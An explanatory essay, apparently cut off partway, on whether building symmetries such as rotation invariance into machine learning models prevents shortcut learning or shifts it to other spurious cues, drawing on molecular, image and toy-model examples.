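# Do built-in invariances prevent shortcut learning or move it elsewhere?

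## Shortcuts, symmetries and what would count as prevention

Shortcut learning happens when a machine learning model predicts from a cue that works on its training data and stops working when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term to group failures that researchers had described under several other names. One was the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the faces of the people asking them.

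One proposed remedy for shortcut learning is to build known facts into the model before training. For instance, rotating a molecule does not change its energy, and an engineer can design a network that always predicts the same energy for a molecule, whatever its orientation. That network cannot use orientation as a shortcut. It may then learn the chemistry, or it may learn another cue that is just as unreliable. Researchers disagree about which to expect, and telling the two outcomes apart takes some care.

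### Why ordinary tests miss shortcuts

A cue is any property of the input that a model could use to predict the label, the answer attached to each training example. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can score well by detecting grass. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail on a cow standing on a beach. Grass is the shortcut, which many papers call a "spurious feature". The intended feature is the animal, because it still predicts the label "cow" when the scene changes.

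What counts as a shortcut depends on the task. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) call a correlation between the label and an input feature spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Their running example is a classifier that separates landbirds from waterbirds. The background is a shortcut if the aim is to recognise the bird. If the aim were to sort the same photographs by habitat, the background would be the intended feature and the plumage would be spurious.

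In drug discovery, chemists want to know which small molecules (ligands) will bind to a given protein. Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, studied a popular dataset of 102 proteins, with 22,886 known binders and over a million decoys, which are molecules chosen to resemble the binders in physical properties but not in structure. Networks trained on three-dimensional images of protein and ligand together reached an average AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of binders above decoys. A second set, trained with a single dummy atom in place of each protein, also scored 0.98. Blanking out the protein in the first networks' test data changed their AUC by 0.0006 on average. These networks were making almost no use of the protein, even though binding depends on both molecules. Chen and colleagues attributed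 the high scores to similarities among the known binders and to patterns left by the way the decoys were selected.

The networks scored 0.98 on molecules they had not seen in training, but this test did not expose the shortcut. Developers usually split their data at random into training and test sets. Both sets then come from one distribution, so a cue that predicts the label in one predicts it about equally well in the other. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, stars are always in the top right or bottom left, moons are in the top left or bottom right, and stars are larger than moons. A network can therefore classify the images correctly by location, by the number of white pixels, or by shape. All three rules score the same on held-out images of the same kind, so no number of such images can show which rule a network has learned.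 Moving the shapes around reduced a standard fully connected network to random guessing, which means that it had learned location. A test like this, on data from a different distribution than the training data, is called a shifted test or an out-of-distribution (OOD) test.

### Ordinary training and environments

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the model f with the lowest average loss over all n training examples:

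(1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

That average does not favour shape over location. Steinmann and colleagues give two reasons why models often rely on the shortcut. It may be easier to learn, or the relevant feature may be noisier in the data at hand.

The average also ignores where each example came from, which can matter a good deal. Geirhos and colleagues discuss a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise hospital systems from their X-ray scans, for example by a metal token that appeared on them. Combined with each hospital's pneumonia rate, this gave decent predictions, but performance dropped on scans from new hospitals. A token that appears on all of one hospital's scans cannot separate sick from healthy patients within that hospital, so someone who compared hospitals instead of pooling them could have noticed the problem. Each hospital's scans form an environment, meaning a part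 of the training data collected under its own conditions. In chemistry, an environment might be all the molecules that share one scaffold, the core structure to which chemists attach other groups. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a training method that uses such comparisons to seek a representation for which one predictor is optimal in every environment.

### Symmetry, with a water molecule

A computer program represents a water molecule as a list of three atoms with three coordinates each. Rotating the molecule can change all nine numbers, but the energy stays the same. The forces on the atoms keep their strength and rotate with the molecule.

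The mathematics of this starts from groups. A symmetry group is a set of transformations in which any two combine into another member of the set and each has an inverse that undoes it. The quarter turns of a square (0°, 90°, 180° and 270°) form a small group, and the rotations of three-dimensional space form an infinite one. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, define the orbit of an input x as everything that the group can turn it into, {g·x : g ∈ G}. Under quarter turns, the orbit of a photograph is four pictures. Under all rotations, the orbit of the water molecule is the molecule in every possible orientation. Two definitions follow, each holding for every transformation g and every input x:

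- f is invariant if f(g·x) = f(x)
- f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x)

An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them. The energy is invariant under rotation and the forces are equivariant. *When Does Global Attention Help?* (2025) notes that a model with an invariant energy yields equivariant forces if it computes them from the gradient of the energy. If E(Rx) = E(x) for every rotation R, then by the chain rule, differentiating both sides with respect to x gives Rᵀ∇E(Rx) = ∇E(x). Multiplying by R gives ∇E(Rx) = R∇E(x). The force is minus the gradient, so it turns with the molecule.

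An invariant function gives the same output for every input in an orbit, so it cannot use any cue that varies within an orbit, such as the orientation of a lone molecule. It can still use every cue that stays constant there. A rotation-invariant model can therefore use molecular weight, which rotation does not change. Heavier compounds tend to bind more strongly, and *Improving generalisability of 3D binding affinity models in low data regimes* (2024) warns drug designers against models that rely on this, since larger drug candidates fail more often.

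The symmetry also has to hold for the task. *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* (Otto, Zolman and colleagues, 2023) points out that a 6 turned upside down is a 9. A digit classifier with full rotational invariance could not tell them apart.

### Three ways to impose a symmetry

**Architecture.** A designer can restrict the network to operations that respect the group, for example by letting it compute only from the distances between atoms, which rotation doesn't change. The symmetry then holds for any setting of the network's weights, including the random ones before training. Of the three methods, only this one guarantees the symmetry in general, but the guarantee covers only the chosen group. A network with built-in rotation symmetry may still treat a molecule and its mirror image inconsistently. The guarantee also requires the implementation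 to match the mathematics. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) showed that commonly used convolutional layers can detect absolute location from effects at the image border, although Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same filter at every position in an image, could not use the location shortcut in the stars-and-moons task.

**Data augmentation** leaves the network unchanged and trains it on transformed copies of the data. For molecules, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, describe adding randomly rotated structures with the same energies and correspondingly rotated forces. The error shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many. A carefully chosen set of rotations can make the symmetrization exact, but only for models that are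 polynomials of limited degree. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) roughly estimates how many orientations are needed to cover the sphere. If the farthest atom that matters is 4 Å from the centre and the potential changes noticeably over 0.1 Å, the number is about 4π·4²/0.1² ≈ 20,000. The paper describes this as attainable, especially since large datasets already contain similar atomic surroundings in many orientations.

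**Symmetry penalty.** The developer adds a term to the training loss that grows as the model departs from the symmetry:

total loss = task loss + λ · average of ‖f(g·x) − g·f(x)‖²

*Improving Equivariance in State-of-the-Art Supervised Depth and Normal Predictors* (2023) uses a penalty of this form for image models and allows the trained model to break the symmetry to some degree. The weight λ controls how much it can do so, and *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning* (2024) treats λ as a setting to adjust to the task.

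Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, measured the gap between guaranteed and learned symmetry by rotating small clusters of atoms and checking how far the outputs of 64 pretrained potentials deviated from the exact rule. Families with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98 out of 1, while the PET, ORB and AllScAIP families, which have to learn it, scored near 0. A model can score near 0 and still be only slightly wrong about rotations, because the score falls exponentially with the error, measured against a reference size of 10⁻³. An error five times that size already scores below 0.01.

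### Other physical constraints

Developers can also build in physical laws that are not symmetries of this kind, and energy conservation is the one that most often causes confusion. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, 2024) explains that models usually compute forces as derivatives of the energy, which ensures that a simulation conserves energy, while some newer models predict forces directly for speed and lose that guarantee. Noether's theorem links symmetries of a dynamical system to conservation laws, but in a neural network the two are separate design choices. Rotational symmetry relates a model's predictions for one structure in different orientations, while conservation relates a structure's forces to the energies of slightly deformed structures nearby. The scores from Hänseroth and Dreßler show that a model can do well on either test and badly on the other. PET-OAM-XL scored 0.000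 on rotation and 0.997 on agreement between forces and energy, while a small direct-force version of the eSEN model scored 0.932 and 0.006.

Developers can also add a governing equation, such as a known equation of fluid flow, to the loss, so that training penalizes outputs that violate it. Otto and colleagues liken symmetry penalties to this technique. Both steer training but don't guarantee that the trained model will satisfy the constraint. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) distinguishes constraints in the architecture, which change the functions a model can represent, from terms in the loss, which only make some of those functions more likely to be learned. Evidence about one kind of constraint may not apply to another.

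### A test for prevention and relocation

When a developer blocks one shortcut, the result is prevention if the model then relies more on the intended feature and does better on shifted tests, and relocation if it relies more on another shortcut. Telling these apart requires training two models on the same data, one with the block and one without, and measuring how much each relies on the blocked cue, how much it relies on each of the other cues, and how accurate it is when each cue in turn stops predicting the label.

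The stars and moons example illustrates the predictions. The unblocked network classifies by location. Suppose the developer blocks location and, for simplicity, that the new network uses a single cue.

| Measurement, compared with the unblocked network | Prevention | Relocation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on location | falls | falls |
| Reliance on shape | rises | no change |
| Reliance on pixel count | no change | rises |
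| Accuracy when location no longer predicts the label | rises | rises |
| Accuracy when size no longer predicts the label | stays high | falls to chance |

The fourth row can mislead a developer who blocks location and then tests on shuffled locations. Accuracy will improve whether the block prevented shortcut learning or moved it to pixel counting, because pixel counting also works on shuffled locations. With an exact invariance, this result is close to automatic, because if f(g·x) = f(x), moving the inputs along their orbits cannot change the accuracy. Only the last row separates the two outcomes by accuracy alone, and under relocation the blocked network does worse there than the unmodified network. Real models mix cues, so their results will fall somewhere between the columns. A block may also produce neither outcome if the model never used the blocked cue or finds nothing to replace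 it.

To measure how much a model relies on a cue, researchers change that cue in the input and leave the rest alone, as Chen and colleagues did when they blanked out the protein. Showing that a cue predicts the label is weaker evidence. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) trained a classifier to guess which of 1,815 authors had published a molecule, then predicted the molecule's activity against a protein from those guesses and the protein's identity alone. The AUC was 0.652, compared with 0.656 for a model that saw the molecule's structure. Models could therefore use the habits of individual chemists as a shortcut, but this result doesn't establish that models trained on structure do, because the author guesses preserve much of the structure. Simple probes recovered most of the structural features that Blevins and Quigley checked. When cues overlap this much, researchers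 can't change one and hold the others fixed, so benchmarks with several deliberately planted shortcuts are useful.

Researchers hold four views of what built-in invariances do. On the prevention view, a correct symmetry rules out a whole class of false cues, so the model relies more on the intended feature. On the relocation view, training still rewards whichever remaining cue is easiest, so the model moves to another shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case in Amazon's hiring tool, which could infer gender from the names of women's colleges even without applicants' names. On the inferred-invariance view, an algorithm should find invariances by comparing environments, because people rarely know in advance which ones a task needs. On the scale view, enough data and a large enough model make the constraint unnecessary. Its supporters can point to *How unconstrained machine-learning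 models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which reports that unconstrained models learn approximate equivariance to high accuracy from simple augmentation. They can also point to the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3, which *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026) names as the most prominent case of a return to non-equivariant designs, though that paper also cites evidence that equivariance still helps at scale.

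## The case that a correct symmetry prevents shortcuts

An exactly invariant model cannot use any cue that varies within an orbit. Suppose an accident of file preparation left every toxic molecule in a training set pointing along the x-axis and every harmless one along the y-axis. An ordinary network could score perfectly by reading off the direction, but a rotation-invariant network could not.

More training does not change this. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, prove that gradient descent on an equivariant network takes exactly the same path even if someone first rotates every training example by a different amount. The proof assumes only that the loss stays the same when prediction and label rotate together. Training on the toxicity data therefore gives the network the same weights as training on a randomly rotated copy in which direction predicts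 nothing.

So a correct symmetry certainly blocks some cues. Whether the model then turns to the intended feature is a separate matter.

### What averaging over an orbit buys

An engineer can make any model invariant by averaging its outputs over the orbit of the input:

Qf(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ f(g·x)

Here |G| is the number of transformations in the group. For an infinite group such as the rotations, the sum becomes an integral that weights every rotation equally. The average is invariant because moving x along its orbit only reorders the terms. Any model splits into two parts, f = Qf + f⊥, where the remainder f⊥ averages to zero over every orbit. For example, under the group that flips the sign of a number, f(x) = x² + 3x has the average x² and the remainder 3x.

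Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, use this split to calculate what invariance is worth. They assume that the true function f\* is invariant, that the labels carry only independent noise with mean zero, and that the input distribution is itself symmetric, so that x and g·x are equally likely. With squared error, the result is

error(f) − error(Qf) = average of f⊥(x)²

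The averaged model Qf differs from the true function f\* by f\* − Qf, which is constant on each orbit. The remainder, f⊥ = f − Qf, averages to zero on each orbit. When every point of an orbit is equally likely, the product of the two also averages to zero, so the mean squared error of f equals that of Qf plus the mean square of f⊥. Under these assumptions, averaging never increases this error, and it reduces it whenever f was not already invariant.

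For linear regression with n examples, d input features (n > d + 1) and noise variance σ², Elesedy and Zaidi also show that the expected gain is σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1), where dim A is the number of independent directions that averaging removes. With d = 10, n = 31 and σ² = 1, the gain is 0.45 if the target is invariant under every reordering of the ten features (dim A = 9), but 0.05 if it is invariant only under a reflection of one feature (dim A = 1). Both gains shrink as n grows, which supporters of the scale view can cite.

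If the data are symmetric, all orientations are equally likely and rotation never changes the label. Orientation then carries no information about the label, so there is no orientation shortcut to prevent. In the regression example, the gain comes from discarding noise that the model would otherwise have fitted.

The first result is more useful than this suggests, though, because it holds for any f, regardless of how it was trained. Only the test inputs need to be symmetric. Even if a model has learned an orientation shortcut from badly skewed data, averaging is guaranteed not to increase its error when every orientation is equally common in the test data.

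In a toy example, each photograph has two cues: the species, s = +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the direction the animal faces, t = +1 for right and −1 for left. The label is s, but t always equals s in the training photographs, so either cue predicts it perfectly. Many linear models fit such data perfectly. Gradient descent from a zero start finds the one with the smallest weights, which weights both cues equally, giving f = (s + t)/2. In the test photographs, animals face either way at random.

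- The original model has a mean squared error of 1/2.
- Averaging it over mirror flips, which turn t into −t, leaves s/2 and an error of 1/4.
- Training again with the mirror symmetry built in gives f = s and an error of 0.

Averaging the model over the symmetry after training stops it from using direction but doesn't strengthen its use of species. Building the symmetry in before training does both, and so fully prevents the shortcut, because the model has to put all its weight on species, the only cue left.

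The toy model also shows why the symmetry of the test data matters. On photographs like the training ones, where t equals s, the original model makes no errors, while the averaged one still has an error of 1/4.

### What survives

The calculation gave such a good result because species was the only other cue. Averaging does not change any cue that is constant on orbits.

Add a third cue to the photographs: u = +1 if the animal looks large and −1 if it looks small. Mirror flips do not affect size. Suppose that u also equals s throughout the training data. The unconstrained model becomes (s + t + u)/3 and the mirror-invariant one (s + u)/2. Their errors depend on which cue stops predicting the label:

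| Cue that becomes random | Unconstrained model | Mirror-invariant model |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 0.22 | 0 |
| Size | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The weights on species and size have each risen from a third to a half. A perfectly correct symmetry has both prevented some shortcut learning and moved some elsewhere. Which effect matters more depends on what changes after training. Nothing about the symmetry makes the freed weight go to species rather than size.

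An invariant model loses only an input's position within its orbit, so it can still use anything that distinguishes one orbit from another. Invariance therefore does not remove every cue whose orbit average is zero. For example, the x-component of the line between two atoms averages to zero over all rotations, since it is positive as often as negative, but its square averages to a third of the squared distance between the atoms, which is an invariant cue. Similarly, a network that carries vectors in its hidden layers can turn them into lengths and angles before it produces an output.

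Invariance to translation and rotation removes six dimensions from a molecule's coordinates, three for each. A molecule of 20 atoms has 60 coordinates, so 54 dimensions remain, along with the atom types. A protein of 3,000 atoms loses the same six dimensions out of 9,000. The cues that remain include molecular weight, the similarities among known binders that Chen and colleagues found in the DUD-E data, and the position of a ligand relative to its protein, which a model may have memorised.

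We can't tell how many shortcuts a symmetry removes by counting the dimensions it removes, since one dimension may carry a strong shortcut and fifty others none. But the count does give us reason to expect the prevention view to be most accurate on tasks where the group removes nearly everything except the intended feature.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, by Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), contains such a task. The network had to decide whether a point in 100 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10. An unconstrained network reached 100% accuracy, yet the researchers found a two-dimensional slice of the space in which they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A fully rotation-invariant classifier could not fail in this way. Its output can depend only on the distance from the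 centre, so if it classifies one point on each sphere correctly, it classifies them all correctly. The symmetry removes 99 of the 100 dimensions, and the one that remains is the intended feature.

### Orientation as a cue in real datasets

An orientation shortcut can arise only if the training data favour some orientations. Lawrence and colleagues test for this by splitting a dataset in half, rotating every object in one half at random, and training a small network to tell the halves apart. Their metric is the network's accuracy on held-out objects. No classifier can reliably beat 50% if the original data already contain every orientation equally often, but accuracy can approach 100% if each object comes in one recognisable orientation.

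On QM9, a standard collection of about 133,000 small organic molecules, the classifier reached 98.3%. A version with only 27,000 parameters still reached 98.0%. The probable cause is that the commercial program that generated the molecules' three-dimensional shapes includes options that align them by default. The same test gave 97.9% for simulated structures of aspirin, 79.8% for ethanol, and 99.3% for a dataset of molecules on catalyst surfaces, where the surfaces lie in the xy-plane.

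Orientation is therefore easy to read in these datasets. A second metric measures how well orientation predicts the label. A small equivariant network with random, untrained weights assigns an orientation to each object, and another network tries to predict the label from that orientation alone. Lawrence and colleagues compare its performance with its performance after the objects are randomly rotated. A ratio of 1 means orientation didn't help. For three properties of QM9 molecules, the ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05. For ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer models of everyday objects in 40 categories, it was 1.41, with an accuracy of 12.5% for the original orientations and 8.9% after random rotation.

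The researchers then trained models with and without random rotations and tested each on original and rotated objects. They also trained an equivariant network of similar size, whose results do not depend on how the test objects are rotated. On QM7b, a smaller molecular dataset, the models had to predict the size and direction of each molecule's dipole moment, a vector that runs between the molecule's negatively and positively charged sides.

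| Training and test | ModelNet40 accuracy | QM9 dipole size, error (10⁻³ debye) | QM7b dipole vector, error (10⁻³ atomic units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training, original test | 78.1% | 275 | 100 |
| Original training, rotated test | 16.9% | 471 | 161 |
| Rotated training, original test | 62.0% | 245 | 52 |
| Rotated training, rotated test | 62.4% | 243 | 53 |
| Equivariant network | 60.1% | 131 | 41 |

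On ModelNet40, the unaugmented model's accuracy falls from 78% to 17% when the test objects are rotated, while the equivariant network scores 60% either way. The equivariant network is the better choice for a robot that finds cups lying on their sides, but it is 18 percentage points less accurate for a catalogue in which every object stands upright. Augmentation lowers accuracy on upright objects by about as much, so the loss is not specific to the equivariant architecture.

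An orientation shortcut may not account for the whole drop from 78% to 17%. A network can fail on a rotated chair because it used "upright" as a clue to the category, or because it has never processed a chair whose points have those coordinates. Results on QM9 suggest that the second explanation matters. Orientation is almost useless for predicting dipole size there, yet the unaugmented model's error still rises from 275 to 471 on rotated molecules. Symmetry fixes both problems, but only the use of orientation as a clue is shortcut learning.

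The results in the molecular columns are more favorable to the prevention view. Augmentation and equivariance both lower the error on the original test molecules, even though the models no longer rely on the orientation cue that is still available there. The augmented rows are the fairer comparison, because the equivariant network differs in more than its symmetry. For the total energy of QM9 molecules, however, the equivariant network did worse on average than the unaugmented model, although the results varied widely between runs.

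Lawrence and colleagues offer two reasons why augmentation hurts on ModelNet40 but not on QM9. The first is that an object's orientation helps somewhat in identifying it, so random rotation destroys useful information, while the alignment of QM9 molecules is a convention that has little to do with their properties.

The other reason is local structure. Whole molecules in QM9 are aligned, but the same small group of atoms can appear at many angles inside them. When the researchers cut out individual atoms with their immediate neighbours, the classifier's accuracy at spotting rotated pieces fell from 98.3% to 65.9%. A model with the symmetry can apply what it learns about a fragment at one angle to the same fragment at other angles. This is plausible but can't be the full explanation, because small patches of ModelNet40 objects also have little preferred orientation (55.6% for patches of ten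 points). The researchers say the causal link is hard to establish. If they are right, much of the gain on QM9 comes from using data more efficiently rather than from blocking shortcuts.

One experiment does involve a clear orientation shortcut. Lawrence and colleagues rotated every QM7b molecule so that its dipole pointed along the z-axis, so a model had to predict only the dipole's size. The second metric rose from 1.03 to 3.54. The unaugmented model's error dropped from 0.100 to 0.037 atomic units, slightly below the equivariant network's 0.041.

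This advantage would be useless in practice, because a chemist would have to know a new molecule's dipole already to align it in this way. A developer who compared the two models on the aligned data would still have chosen the one with the shortcut. The equivariant network had an error of 0.041 with or without the alignment, so the planted shortcut had no effect on it. This is the clearest result in favour of prevention on molecular data.

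### When a correct symmetry costs accuracy

The ModelNet40 result might just reflect the particular networks used. Lawrence and colleagues therefore analyse ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), which they can solve exactly. Of the d features, d₀ are invariant, and the true label depends only on these. The other features may be correlated with them. In this setting, training on every transformed copy of the data is equivalent to deleting the non-invariant features.

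With more examples than features and a vanishing penalty, deleting the non-invariant features always helps, even if the data are not symmetric. The expected error falls from σ²d/(n − d − 1) to σ²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1). With n = 101 examples, d = 50 features and d₀ = 10 invariant features, it falls from 1.00σ² to 0.11σ². Averaging a trained model is riskier because its error can grow without limit when invariant and non-invariant features are strongly correlated. Averaging hurt the cat-and-dog model on its own training distribution for the same reason.

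Augmentation can also hurt when there are more features than examples, which is closer to how large neural networks are trained. The theorem covers the limit in which a few strong patterns, each mixing an invariant with a non-invariant feature, account for nearly all the variation in the data. If there are fewer such patterns than examples, the augmented model does worse. Lawrence and colleagues simulated 100 examples with 500 features, 200 of them invariant, and 50 strong patterns. For these sizes, the limiting formula gives an error of 1.25σ² without augmentation and 2σ² with it. Without augmentation, the model can spread label noise thinly over many weak features. Augmentation removes most of these features and concentrates the noise in the rest.

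This loss is real, and it occurs even when the symmetry is correct. But the theorem applies to error on test data with the same correlations as the training data. A non-invariant feature that correlates with an invariant one is useful while the correlation holds and becomes a shortcut when the correlation breaks. The theorem therefore quantifies the loss from enforcing invariance only when the correlation holds and protection against its breaking isn't needed.

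A case from materials science shows that this can happen with language models too. Gruver and colleagues (2024) wrote crystals as text, atom by atom, and trained a language model to generate new ones. Augmenting the training data by shuffling the atoms in each list made the generated crystals worse, even though the order has no physical meaning. Lawrence and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish original lists from shuffled ones, and it was right 95% of the time, so the original lists evidently followed conventions. A model can use such conventions to predict the next atom, and shuffling removes them.

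Exact symmetry can also make training harder. In *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, Xie and Smidt (2025) study small networks that learn to reproduce the outputs of another network, so a perfect solution is known to exist. They prove that the constraint can divide the possible weights into regions that gradient descent cannot move between. A network that starts in the wrong region then settles on an inferior solution, even though it can represent a better one. Removing the constraint sometimes solved the problem, and the weights the network then found corresponded to a different way of building the symmetry into the hidden layer.

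### Symmetries that delete real signal

The discussion so far has covered only correct symmetries. Critics of built-in invariance also point out that designers get symmetries wrong, and that a wrong one removes part of the intended feature. The standard example is digit recognition, where a 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), sorts the possibilities by what happens to an input x under a transformation g:

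- The symmetry is **correct** at x if g·x can occur in the data and its true label is the one that the symmetry implies.
- It is **incorrect** if g·x can occur but has a different true label.
- It is **extrinsic** if g·x never occurs in the data.

In digit recognition, the effect of a rotation on the label can depend on the digit. A half turn leaves a 0 as a 0, turns a 6 into a 9, and turns a 4 into a shape that is not a digit.

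An incorrect symmetry limits a classifier's accuracy, however much it is trained. An invariant classifier must give the same label to every input in an orbit, so at best it chooses the most common label and gets the rest wrong. Wang and colleagues calculate a limit of 90% for printed digits with invariance to quarter turns and mirror flips, because sixes and nines make up a fifth of the data and the classifier must get half of them wrong. The trained network scored 92.5%, slightly above the limit because in some fonts a 9 is not quite an inverted 6. An ordinary convolutional network scored 96.6%. As the theory predicted, accuracy dropped on sixes, from 95% to 63%, and on nines, from 96% to 76%. On handwritten digits, the invariant network also lost accuracy on twos and fives, which can look like mirror images of each other.

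This objection is sound, but it applies to badly chosen symmetries. It doesn't apply to rotating a molecule, which leaves the molecule's energy unchanged. The objection is stronger for images and text, where few transformations always preserve meaning.

Excessive invariance is a related worry, and a network can learn it even if no designer builds it in. Jacobsen and colleagues built image classifiers that they could run backwards. Each network's final layer contains the class scores and a remainder that the classifier ignores. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the remainder from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first image for all 1,000 categories. A related attack succeeded on a conventional network.

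They blame the standard training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for extracting enough information to predict the label but not for using all the relevant information. To fix this, they add a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the information the network ignores, and they train the main network to make that impossible. These invariances came from ordinary training, so they aren't evidence against built-in symmetry. If anything, they are shortcut learning, since the network relies on a few predictive features and ignores the rest.

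Deliberate invariance can go too far in the same way. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, examined classifiers trained to give the same answer under any sufficiently small change to the pixels. They were more vulnerable than undefended classifiers to changes that alter the true label but not the prediction. Small changes do not form a symmetry group, because enough of them in a row can turn any image into any other. The lesson still applies to symmetries, since a rule that is right for most changes to the input does harm on the ones where it is wrong.

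*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) argues that a symmetry constraint can help even if it doesn't match the task exactly. The researchers trained networks to estimate how far three toy ducks had turned between two pictures. Turning the ducks is the same as turning the picture only when the camera is directly above them. From an angle, a rotated picture is one the camera could never take, and the symmetry is called extrinsic. The equivariant network still beat an ordinary one under every distortion of this kind, especially with little training data. It lost only when the researchers made the symmetry incorrect by reversing the label whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one, which capped its accuracy at 62.5%.

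The 2023 paper, from largely the same group, found limits to this reply. In one experiment, points lay on two interleaved spirals, one above the other. An ordinary network could separate them with a horizontal plane. A network that was invariant to swapping the two levels had to learn the winding boundary between the spirals instead, and its accuracy fell as the share of such data rose. Wang and colleagues count this as harm, and it was harmful on their test data, which matched the training data. But if height had been an accident of how the points were collected, the same result would be a success for prevention, because the symmetry pushed the network away from height and towards the spiral boundary, which would still hold in new data.

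In another experiment, a simulated robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. A policy with built-in mirror symmetry cannot tell left from right by position, but the researchers had coloured the two sides of the workspace in slightly different sets of greys, which still distinguished them. The ordinary network succeeded in 99.5% of trials. The symmetric network, which had to rely on the greys, succeeded in 71.5%.

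## The case that a blocked shortcut is replaced by another

The robot policy with built-in mirror symmetry could not use position, so it relied on faint differences in grey. On the relocation view, developers should expect a similar switch whenever they block one cue and another easy one remains in the data.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers whose developers blocked a cue by editing or resampling the training data, and little comes from networks with an exact symmetry. The reasoning applies to both, because orbit averaging also removes some cues and leaves the others in place. But the effect may be larger or smaller in other settings, such as rotation-invariant models of molecules.

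### Why some cues come first

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label in the training data) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). For example, a background that fills most of a photograph is more available than a small bird in the middle of it.

The researchers generated data with two hidden features and compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier. The core feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut matched it 85% of the time. When the shortcut's signal was 64 times as large as the core feature's, networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer with a standard nonlinearity was enough to produce it, and deeper networks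 were more biased.

They also trained networks to classify birds in photographs where the background was a shortcut. When they shrank the background or removed its colour, the networks classified birds on misleading backgrounds more accurately. Making this cue less available therefore shifted some reliance to the intended feature, which favours the prevention view. But the researchers varied only the background, so the networks had no obvious second shortcut to use.

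In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple symbols in which colour, scale, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images where the cues conflicted, for example with the colour of one class and the shape of another. A fully connected network and a vision transformer classified by colour almost every time and scored at chance on the other cues. When the researchers let colour vary at random during training, scale became the dominant cue. In a similar experiment on photographs of faces, networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. When ethnicity no longer predicted the label, gender became the dominant cue.

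These rankings were much the same for three kinds of network and across ten random starts. For the symbols, simpler cues also ranked higher. Scimeca and colleagues estimated simplicity from the size of the smallest network that could memorise the labels for one cue: about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. If shape were the intended feature, a developer would have to block both colour and scale before the networks relied on it.

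This design favours the relocation view because every cue is equally predictive, so only simplicity can determine which one the model learns. An intended feature that predicted the label better than the remaining shortcuts would have a better chance of being learned. Predictiveness and availability also interact. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, a 2026 paper, measured higher availability for a shortcut when it correlated more strongly with the label.

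### Two shortcuts and one intended feature

Blocking a shortcut can backfire even if availability plays no part. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and so is each of three cues. The first shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time, the second 90% and the intended feature 80%. For a given label, the three cues are independent of one another. The best classifier for such data weights each cue by its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and predicts the sign of the total:

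score = 2.94 · (first shortcut) + 2.20 · (second shortcut) + 1.39 · (intended feature)

Any two of these weights add up to more than the third, so the classifier takes a majority vote. If a developer blocks the first shortcut, the second decides the output whenever it disagrees with the intended feature. The table gives the accuracy of each classifier. A "random" shortcut agrees with the label half the time.

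| Shortcuts blocked | Ordinary test | First random | Second random | Both random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 85% | 87.5% | 65% |
| First | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Blocking the first shortcut helps if that is the only cue that fails. If both fail, it is worse than blocking nothing.

The reason is that the two shortcuts had been correcting each other's mistakes. When both are random, four cases are equally likely. The unblocked classifier is always right if both shortcuts agree with the label and always wrong if neither does. If only one agrees, the intended feature determines the output, and the classifier is right 80% of the time. Its average accuracy is therefore 65%. After the developer blocks the first shortcut, the classifier follows the second regardless of the intended feature, so it is right half the time.

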